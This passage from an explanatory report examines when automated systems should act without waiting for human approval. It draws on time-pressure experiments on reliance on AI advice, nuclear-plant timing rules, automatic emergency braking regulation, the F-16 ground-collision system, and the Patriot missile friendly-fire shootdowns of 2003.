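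A person whose answer can't affect whether the threat does its damage has little to be responsible for, apart from any harm caused by approving a false alarm. This weakens the case for requiring human approval so that somebody is responsible, though some people would still want it.

### How people judge in a hurry

A designer can often reduce D by giving the person less time, but this can lower h and r, which have stayed fixed so far. Suppose D is only 5, but haste reduces h from 0.95 to 0.8 and r from 0.9 to 0.6. With F at 40, the cost of asking rises from 6.9 to 20, the same as the cost of acting at once. If the person is so rushed that they approve everything, h is 1 and r is 0. Asking then costs pD + (1 − p)F, which is the cost of acting at once plus the cost of the delay. This is the problem with the air defense operators who, Bode and Watts argue, approve by default because they have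 no time to check.

*Offloading Score (2026)*, which tests a measure of people's reliance on AI, takes it as established that time pressure increases reliance on outside tools. The experiments mostly support this, with some exceptions that matter here.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave online participants logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants worked with a countdown that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, though they could run over. In an experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked either with or without the countdown throughout, it had these effects:

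| Help from the AI | Accuracy without and with countdown | Seconds per puzzle without and with countdown | Poor advice followed without and with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | n/a |
| Advice shown at the start | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Accuracy gives half credit for the second-best medicine, and "poor advice" means recommending any medicine other than the best one. Under pressure, people who saw the advice at the start stayed almost as accurate but caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes, so overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while r falls. Having people answer first reduced the problem, but it took 14 seconds more per puzzle under pressure, which a short time budget may not allow.

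In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues tested the same participants with and without the countdown and found no significant rise in overreliance on advice shown at the start. Once people had worked with the countdown, they tended to keep working fast after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

Time pressure can also make people ignore advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they then had to weigh an AI's suggestion, using tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. People tended to stick to their first answers, but followed the AI more often when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of shortening the time for a first answer varied with the task. When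 rushed, people may therefore fall back on whichever came first, their own view or the machine's proposal. If the machine proposes acting, falling back on its proposal lowers r, and holding to an initial "no" can lower h.

Time pressure can make professionals rely more on AI too, though they may be harder to sway. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumor cells. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

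The researchers then counted how often someone crossed from the correct side to the wrong side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) without the countdown and the same number with it. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be confident about the difference. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment further in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. The AI's influence was greater under time pressure, and more experienced staff relied on it less.

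*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested a decision that resembles an identity check. Its 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether the faces belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave their own final answer. They changed their minds on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and on 14.8% after a 10-second view. The system's help raised their average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own accuracy.

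People did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The participants also had no special training and could not look at the faces again. Even so, the gap between 78.9% and 92.3% is a reason not to assume that a human check must improve a machine's decisions. These people rejected many correct verdicts and caught few wrong ones, so asking them would be a poor choice even if they answered instantly, unless the mistakes they caught were unusually serious.

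The task that comes closest to an approval step is in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, where participants accepted or rejected a machine's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Showing more about the machine's reasoning helped at both time limits but did not remove the harm from time pressure. Explanations also take time to read. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people under high time pressure responded faster but detected less, and a moderately reliable aid helped little.

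Time pressure may also weaken the sense of responsibility that is one of the main reasons to ask a person. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian military cadets and officers played drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. They made some decisions with an AI's recommendation and some without. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average feeling of responsibility was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. It was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. These differences are small, and participants still felt largely responsible.

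Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but the only effect on decisions they report came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 95.8% of cases that clearly favored attacking, 1.8% of cases that clearly favored not attacking, and 60.3% of cases with a moral conflict. A 4-second limit apparently doesn't have to change a decision when the scenario is simple enough. Each of these experiments compared only two or three time limits, so none shows how steeply h and r fall as time shrinks. A designer has to measure that for the task at hand.

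### Buying more time

A machine can sometimes avoid choosing between waiting and acting on its own by taking a small step that leaves the main decision open, such as moving a few files to another disk while the user decides what to delete.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe software assistants that managed meetings for their research group. An early version learned when to leave a decision to its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. This ended the waiting, but the software wasn't good enough to make the decisions. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

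Their replacement compares whole sequences of steps before choosing one. For a plan to ask a person, wait until time T and then let the machine decide, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ f(t)[Qₚ − W(t)] dt + [1 − G(T)][Qₘ − W(T)]

Here f(t) is the probability density of getting an answer at time t, and G(T) is the probability of getting one by T. Qₚ and Qₘ are the expected quality of the person's and the machine's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. In the full model, decision quality can also change with time. The best T is later when the machine decides badly and earlier when waiting does more harm, but the fixed five-minute wait did not depend on either.

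The model also includes steps that postpone the deadline but have a downside, such as delaying a meeting by 15 minutes to give the user longer to reply. Such steps need planning too. One early assistant delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, when one longer delay would have annoyed people less. The new version ran around the clock for months and made thousands of choices about when to ask. Scerri and colleagues judged those choices consistently sensible, though mishandling a meeting does less harm than a failure would in most emergencies where time is short.

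### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers draw the boundary between human and automatic action explicitly. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for any fast-acting fault, which typically means one that needs a response in less than 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains to inspectors how to apply the rule. When a plant's owner wants to rely on staff to start a safety system, the safety analysis has to show that

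the longer of 30 minutes and the time to diagnose and plan + time to carry out the action < time until the system must start

All times are counted from when the operators learn that the safety system is needed. Suppose operators need 12 minutes to work out what is wrong and 5 minutes to start the cooling. They would probably finish in 17 minutes, but the analysis has to assume 35. If the cooling must start within 25 minutes, the system should start it automatically.

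The margin exists because operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, facing many alarms and not yet sure what is happening. ONR treats the 30 minutes as a design principle and did not derive it from a systematic study of how long operators need. The principle encourages engineers to build systems large enough to manage without operators for a while, for example by storing enough cooling water, which gives operators time to make decisions later in the accident. ONR also warns inspectors that time is never the only influence on operators' performance, and that training, procedures and the design of the controls may matter more.

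During the half hour, operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically or step in if it fails. But they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggers it persists. These rules fit the cost comparison because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but a damaged reactor is far worse, so F is small next to L.

American engineers have used time limits in a similar way. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests that a plant design had to pass before its designers could assume in the safety analysis that operators would start or control a safety system. If the design failed, they had to automate the action or redesign the system. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers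 how to calculate, validate and track the times for such actions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once considered requiring plants to automate more of their operators' work. In a rough 1982 estimate, described in the NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. The staff estimated that the change would cost $72 million and gave it medium priority, with very large uncertainties. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without new rules, because plants had since improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures and completed individual safety reviews.

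ONR allows exceptions to its 30-minute rule when the person is already engaged in the task and the right response is obvious. Its example is a crane driver keeping control of a load or reacting to an alarm. The driver is at the controls, only a few things can go wrong, and the correct action is always to stop the crane, so a safety analysis can assume the driver will respond much sooner.

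## Why does automatic emergency braking not ask the driver?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) doesn't ask the driver because once the car can predict a crash fairly reliably, there is almost no time left for an answer. The car therefore decides both whether to act and how, usually by braking hard without steering. A warning normally comes first, which gives the driver a chance to act, and the driver can often override the braking once it starts.

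### One emergency, step by step

Suppose a driver traveling at 100 km/h is looking at a phone and hasn't noticed a stationary car in the lane ahead. Cameras, radar or both detect the stationary car, and software checks that it is in the path ahead rather than the next lane. The software then estimates the time to collision, much as TCAS calculates tau. At a distance of 100 meters, the time to collision is 3.6 seconds.

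If the driver still hasn't braked as that number falls, the car gives a warning. In this example, the warning comes 2.6 seconds before impact, when the cars are 72 meters apart. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the US road safety regulator, an AEB system then brakes by itself if the driver hasn't braked, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Here, it starts braking one second after the warning, with 44 meters left. Braking at 9 m/s², close to the most that tires can manage on a dry road, the car stops with about a meter and a half to spare.

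In many cars, the driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply. But the stop takes only about three seconds, so this mainly helps a driver who was already watching the road.

### How long drivers take to react

In 2000, the human factors researcher Marc Green reviewed studies of braking times and found that they depend heavily on what the driver expects. Drivers who know they will have to brake take 0.7 to 0.75 seconds to get a foot onto the pedal. Drivers responding to a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, take about 1.25 seconds, and drivers who are surprised take about 1.5 seconds.

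In some of the US tests for AEB, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a robot brakes like a fairly quick but gentle driver. It presses the brake one second after the warning, with enough force to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 4 m/s²). In the example above, a driver who did this without any help from the car would still hit the stationary car at about 74 km/h. A driver who braked as hard as possible after one second would stop in time, but one who started braking after 1.5 seconds would hit it at about 54 km/h even with the hardest braking.

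An approval button would add delay. A driver who understands the situation well enough to approve braking can just press the brake pedal, which is faster. The warning already prompts the driver to act, and automatic braking is for drivers who don't respond in time.

The car could ask sooner, say five seconds before impact, but an attentive driver may not have started braking by then. Someone who plans to brake at a moderate 4 m/s² can wait until 3.5 seconds before impact, so most questions at five seconds would be false alarms. If the car asked later to avoid them, the driver's answer would come too late.

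Pedestrians can leave even less time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents automakers, simulated a US test in which a child steps out from behind parked cars. According to NHTSA (2024), the simulated car had about 0.35 seconds to identify the child and start braking, which is half the time drivers need even when they expect to brake.

### Does braking prevent more crashes than warning?

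Some cars have only the warning, so crash records allow a rough comparison between alerting the driver and braking without waiting for a response. Two studies compare equipped cars with cars that had neither feature. *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The other is a 2022 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which automakers and the US government pool their data. It drew on 12 million police-reported crashes in 13 states, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

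| Reduction in crashes | Warning only | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes (IIHS) | 27% | 50% |
| Rear-end crashes with injuries (IIHS) | 20% | 56% |
| Rear-end crashes (PARTS, 2022) | 16% | 49% |

The PARTS figures imply that for every 100 crashes in cars with neither feature, there would be 84 in cars with only a warning and 51 in cars with both a warning and automatic braking. Cars that brake themselves had about 39% fewer crashes than cars that only warn, and the IIHS figures imply a difference of about 32%. Nobody assigned the cars to drivers at random, so differences between the drivers or the cars may explain part of this. But the gap is large in both studies, as one would expect if many drivers respond to a warning too late or not at all.

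A newer PARTS study matched automakers' records of each car's equipment with police crash reports. The data covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) from MITRE, the nonprofit that publishes the partnership's research. Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* explains that the analysis used about 2.1 million of those crashes, from 16 states. AEB again reduced rear-end crashes by 49% overall. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023, according to MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*.

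The effect on frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars was much smaller, at 9%. Darkness may be part of the reason, since NHTSA reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. A PARTS follow-up from November 2025 looked only at crashes that injured someone. MITRE reports that AEB was associated with up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes, again with the best results in the newest cars.

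### Why the car brakes so late

Braking earlier might prevent more crashes, but Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* that an early intervention annoys drivers who could still have avoided the crash comfortably. They describe several ways to choose when to act. Some systems act when the time to collision falls below a fixed threshold, and others wait until just before the crash becomes unavoidable. A third approach waits until the driver can no longer avoid the crash without braking or steering harder than people find comfortable.

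Some simple physics gives the last possible moments. A car traveling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It covers that distance at its original speed in v/(2a), so this is the time to collision at which it must start braking for a stationary car:

last moment to brake = v ÷ (2a)

To steer around the car instead, it has to move sideways by a distance y. With a constant sideways acceleration a_y, this takes

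last moment to steer = √(2y ÷ a_y)

The time needed to brake rises in proportion to speed, while the time needed to steer stays the same. The table is based on braking at 9 m/s² and moving 2 meters sideways at 5 m/s².

| Speed (km/h) | Last moment to brake (seconds before impact) | Last moment to steer (seconds before impact) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 58 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
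| 100 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| 120 | 1.85 | 0.89 |

Below about 58 km/h, the car can stop in time even if it starts braking only once the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. Above that speed, the car must start braking earlier, while the driver could still steer around the obstacle.

A more detailed simulation by Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, found the crossover at about the same speed. They allowed for the fraction of a second brakes need to reach full force, and limited the steering to a lane change that a skilled driver could manage. At 60 km/h, the last moment to brake was 1.09 seconds before impact, and the last moment to steer was 1.01 seconds before. When the stationary car blocked only half of the approaching car's width, steering was already the better option at 50 km/h.

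### When the driver would rather steer

At 100 km/h, the car must start braking about two-thirds of a second before the driver's last chance to swerve, or it won't stop in time. A driver who was about to avoid the crash by changing lanes may therefore see the braking as a mistake. Hard braking can also make it harder to swerve, because tires that are using most of their grip to slow the car have less left for turning it.

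Waiting to brake until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle would avoid this disagreement, but a car travelling at 100 km/h would then hit the obstacle at about 65 km/h. Designers therefore have to choose between braking when the driver may have a better plan and braking too late to prevent the collision.

Braking is a good default because a swerve needs empty space, and the car may not know whether there is any. Esquer and colleagues add that slowing down makes a crash less severe even when it doesn't prevent it. A failed swerve can leave the car traveling almost as fast as before. The main exception is when another vehicle is following closely, because braking may then cause a rear-end collision.

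### What the US standard requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 requires both a warning and automatic braking on new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded. Both have to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when the car is approaching another vehicle, and between 10 and 73 km/h when it is approaching a pedestrian. The standard also sets track tests in which the car must not touch the target at all. The Code of Federal Regulations gives these speeds:

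| Target | Speed of the tested car (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80, or 70–100 if the robot also brakes |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the robot also brakes |
| Car ahead that starts braking | 50 or 80 |
| Pedestrian crossing in the open | 10–60 |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 |
| Stationary pedestrian | 10–55 |
| Pedestrian walking along the road | 10–65 |

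Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark. Two further tests, both at 80 km/h, check for unneeded braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives between two cars parked 4.5 meters apart. In both tests, the automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver.

NHTSA's standard lets manufacturers choose when braking starts, provided that the car passes the tests. But to stop from 80 km/h without touching a stationary car, a car must start braking while the driver still has time to steer around it. The manufacturer can program the car to stop braking if the driver swerves, and it can still pass because the test driver holds the wheel almost straight. However, the software can't detect a swerve before it begins.

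The regulator estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Most new cars already have some form of AEB, mainly because of a voluntary agreement from 2016, but that agreement requires much less than the standard. A car can meet it by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), although many current systems do far better.

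### The automakers' objections

Automakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its new standard in 2024, partly because they considered the no-contact tests too hard to pass every time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that only one car in NHTSA's 2023 research avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario involving a vehicle ahead, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the car was cheaper than average and hadn't been designed for the new standard, and that the law allows it to set standards that push technology forward. In a separate IIHS test at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that always avoided a stationary car rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024.

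The regulator made one concession to the Alliance, which had shown that a narrow car in the hidden-child test would have only 0.15 seconds to react at the edge of the permitted tolerances. The regulator agreed that this was stricter than it had intended and changed the test's layout.

The more important dispute is about false alarms. Toyota argued that AEB has to act earlier at higher speeds, when no system can predict what the driver ahead will do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or change direction on their own. Both companies wanted the standard to allow light contact at up to 10 km/h, so that cars could wait a little longer before braking.

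The agency called the predicted rise in unneeded braking speculative because the companies had offered no data to support it. But the agency had no data on how often unneeded braking happens either, and it assumed in its analysis that the rate would stay the same. It argued that some additional unneeded braking was unlikely to change the conclusion, because the estimated benefits of the standard were 17 to 21 times the costs.

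This is a good argument for requiring effective AEB, but a weaker one for requiring no contact. The agency estimated that allowing light contact with pedestrians would lead to one more death, three more serious injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries a year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits from the pedestrian part of the standard. It would take much less harm from extra unneeded braking to cancel out that 4.9% than to cancel out the whole benefit. It is not known whether stopping slightly earlier causes that much more unneeded braking.

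### How often do cars brake for nothing?

Automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes when it doesn't need to. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in 2021 after a software update that could make them brake unexpectedly. In 2024, the US regulator expanded an investigation of Honda Accords and CR-Vs, covering about three million cars, after complaints that they had braked with nothing in the way. The main danger is that the car behind doesn't stop in time.

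Recalls and complaints show that some systems brake unnecessarily, but not how often. Many drivers never report a brief, harmless jolt, and others may report braking that was justified by something they hadn't seen. To measure the rate, researchers would need a record of every activation and a way to judge which ones were necessary.

The crash statistics don't settle the matter either. The 49% reduction in the 2022 PARTS study applies when the striking car has AEB. If a car brakes for nothing and the car behind hits it, the car that braked is the one struck, so this measure doesn't count the harm against its AEB.

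NHTSA argues that the two track tests cover the most common causes of unneeded braking and that investigations and recalls can deal with the rest. The Alliance objects that it is unfair to demand more sensitive systems and then recall cars for being too sensitive. NHTSA replies that the standard doesn't require any car to brake unnecessarily, so a car that does has an engineering fault.

Unneeded braking should also become less dangerous as more of the cars behind have AEB. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* gives some indirect evidence. Red light cameras tend to cause rear-end crashes because drivers stop more suddenly, and the researchers expect fewer of these crashes as AEB spreads.

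### A proposal to delay the standard

New cars from most manufacturers currently have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate from September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 1, 2031, with a similar two-year extension for small manufacturers. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces this as an extension, but the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

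The agency's reason is that the technology hasn't progressed as much as it expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. These results support part of what the automakers said in 2024. The agency is also asking for data on unneeded braking and its risks, which both sides lacked in the earlier dispute.

Safety campaigners oppose the delay. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) notes that the industry already had more than five years to comply, and that the government is meanwhile trying to speed up the arrival of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The automakers have asked a federal court to review the standard, but that case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

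### Who can override the brakes or switch them off?

UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in the European Union and many other places, requires a way for the driver to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency can count, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the turn signal. The US standard has no equivalent clause, so manufacturers decide whether and how a driver can interrupt the braking.

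The UN regulation and the US standard also differ on letting drivers switch AEB off in advance. The UN regulation lets manufacturers provide an off switch, as long as using it takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on the next time the car starts. The US standard bans any control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, except in police vehicles. It still allows AEB to switch off as a side effect of something else, such as a towing mode.

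Automakers wanted an off switch for situations such as racetracks, parades and cars with a kayak overhanging the windshield. Volkswagen supplied data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe that had made over 12 million trips. Drivers had switched automatic emergency braking off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars, and on fewer than 0.005% of trips. NHTSA replied that roads and driving habits in the United States are different, and that a well-designed system would detect something like a kayak and switch itself off.

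The data suggest that an off switch would reduce the benefits of AEB only slightly, at least among drivers like those in Europe, and that few drivers feel much need for one. An off switch doesn't help in an emergency, because the driver has to use it beforehand. A driver whose car is braking for no reason at 100 km/h needs to be able to override it, and the UN regulation is clearer about overriding.

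### A fighter jet that waits for the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the idea of acting late further than AEB does. The US Air Force began installing it in F-16 fighters in 2014 to stop pilots from flying into the ground when they lose consciousness or lose track of where they are. The system continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if it pulled up immediately and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the path gets too close to the ground, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls it into a climb. The pilot can override it.

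Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that intervened early would be useless to them. The developers therefore ranked avoiding the ground third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They timed the maneuver to start only after an alert pilot who meant to pull up would have done so. Asking the pilot then would be pointless, because a pilot who could answer would probably be pulling up already.

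On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he couldn't respond. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive, and he regained consciousness and survived. By the early 2020s, the system had been credited with saving at least ten F-16s and their pilots. These are judgments about individual incidents, without a comparison group like the one in the AEB studies, but it is hard to see what else would have saved a pilot in a case like the Arizona dive.

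Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than AEB. The ground doesn't move and the system has a map of it, whereas AEB has to use sensors to detect what is ahead and predict how it will move. When the system intervenes unnecessarily, a jet is also less likely than a car to have another vehicle close behind it. A pilot heading for the ground would normally also want to roll upright and pull up, so the system can wait until the last moment without having to choose between the pilot's maneuver and its own.

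## Who decides to fire in missile defense?

In most missile defense systems, a person gives the final permission to fire. By then, software or other crew members have usually decided what the approaching object is, and their judgment largely determines whether the person gives permission. An operator whose screen shows an incoming missile has little reason to refuse and may have less than a minute to decide.

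### From detection to interception

A typical engagement has seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Go decision or means? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar or satellite picks up an object | Neither, though nobody can fire at an object the sensors miss |
| Track | Software joins the detections into a path and projects it forward | Neither |
| Classify | Software or a person labels the object, for example as a ballistic missile, a friendly aircraft or a decoy | Most of the go decision |
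| Assign | Software picks an interceptor, a launcher and a moment to fire | Means |
| Authorize | A person approves the launch, or an earlier setting permits it | The formal go decision |
| Launch | The interceptor leaves and steers toward the target | Means |
| Assess | Sensors check whether it hit | A new go decision if it missed, because someone must decide whether to fire again |

Classification matters so much because the rules for opening fire depend on it. If a crew may shoot at any ballistic missile heading for a city, labeling an object as one nearly authorizes the shot. The operator who then has to approve the shot usually sees a symbol on a screen, based on the same radar data the software used. So the operator's chance of rejecting a false alarm (r in the earlier cost comparison) is low, however careful they are.

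Software classifies an object by its speed, height, path and radar signature. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A missing reply is ambiguous, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder would reply.

For this step, the Pentagon wants AI software that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). In its request to companies, it acknowledges that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart. It wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst, to a supervisor or straight to another machine. An operator could at least use the scores to see which labels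 are unreliable, provided that the scores are still accurate in a war, when the data differ from those used to build the software.

### What happens if the operator does nothing?

Most of these systems have several operating modes, and the important difference between the modes is what happens when nobody intervenes. The times below are approximate.

| System | If the operator does nothing | Time available |
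|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch gun | Fires, in automatic mode | About 2 to 5 seconds once a missile is in range |
| Patriot, against aircraft and missiles | Holds fire in semi-automatic mode, fires in automatic mode | Often about a minute or less |
| Aegis, a warship's main air defense system | Holds fire in every mode except the most automated | Half a minute to several minutes |
| Iron Dome, against short-range rockets | Holds fire | Seconds to a few minutes |

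Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can search, track, fire and check its own results. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 kilometers. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters per second covers that distance in five seconds, and one flying at 900 meters per second takes less than two. That is too little time for a person to usefully approve each shot, so the crew makes the decision to fire earlier, when it switches the gun to automatic. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile.

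A ship's Phalanx gun poses risks whether the crew leaves it off or on. In 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, and several rounds hit the nearby battleship USS Missouri, though nobody was hurt.

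Aegis has more time because its radar and missiles reach much further. A missile skimming the waves at 300 meters per second takes about 83 seconds to arrive after it comes over the horizon 25 kilometers away. *Army of None* (2018), by the defense analyst Paul Scharre, describes four Aegis modes. In three of them, a person has to approve the launch. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that matches criteria the crew set in advance, though the crew can still stop it with a switch.

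Patriot crews generally used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, and semi-automatic mode against aircraft. This division is reasonable if the system can distinguish missiles from aircraft, but it failed to do so twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### A British Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a US Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the inquiry summary that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. To the soldiers in the control station, it looked as if a missile was coming straight at them.

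The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and followed their rules for self-defense. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many weapons from around the world that Iraq was not known to have. The battery queried the jet's IFF and got no response, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its own IFF codes. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had limited access to information from outside the battery about what was flying nearby.

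The soldiers' training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its path changed.

However, the crew would have found it hard to justify holding fire, because a delay could have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile. They had time to fire within the minute but no independent way to check the label. A radio link showing friendly flights would have done more to protect the Tornado than an extra minute with the same screen.

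### An American F/A-18, ten days later

On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that Patriot crews had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

According to Scharre, nobody gave an order to shoot. The launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing. When a ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, an officer at battalion headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready so that it could respond if necessary. But the battery's control system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

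The standby setting had served as a form of consent, but the same action that prepared the launchers also released them to fire. The officer therefore made the decision while trying to keep it open. The crew had effectively no time to decide, because they didn't know a decision was being made. A separate command to fire would have given someone the chance to check the track again.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently with success, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified even one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real threats. In practice, two of the eleven targets that Patriots fired at were friendly jets. The board found that crews had run the system largely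 automatically and that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed badly. It recommended giving operators more awareness of engagements and more control over them.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the human role in the shootdowns and wrote about it again in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He thinks more human control would help little on its own. The Army had automated most of the job without working out what the remaining people should contribute, which left them watching a machine that was nearly always right. People are bad at this kind of monitoring and soon stop checking. Hawley also criticizes the training, whose rote drills taught crews to operate the console but didn't give them the expertise to question its output. Misclassified tracks weren't new in 2003, since tests had revealed them during Patriot's development.

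Hawley's argument is hard to test, because there were only a few such accidents and each had several causes. But it fits the findings of the inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado, in which the Patriot crew acted as they had been trained.

### USS Vincennes, where people made the mistake

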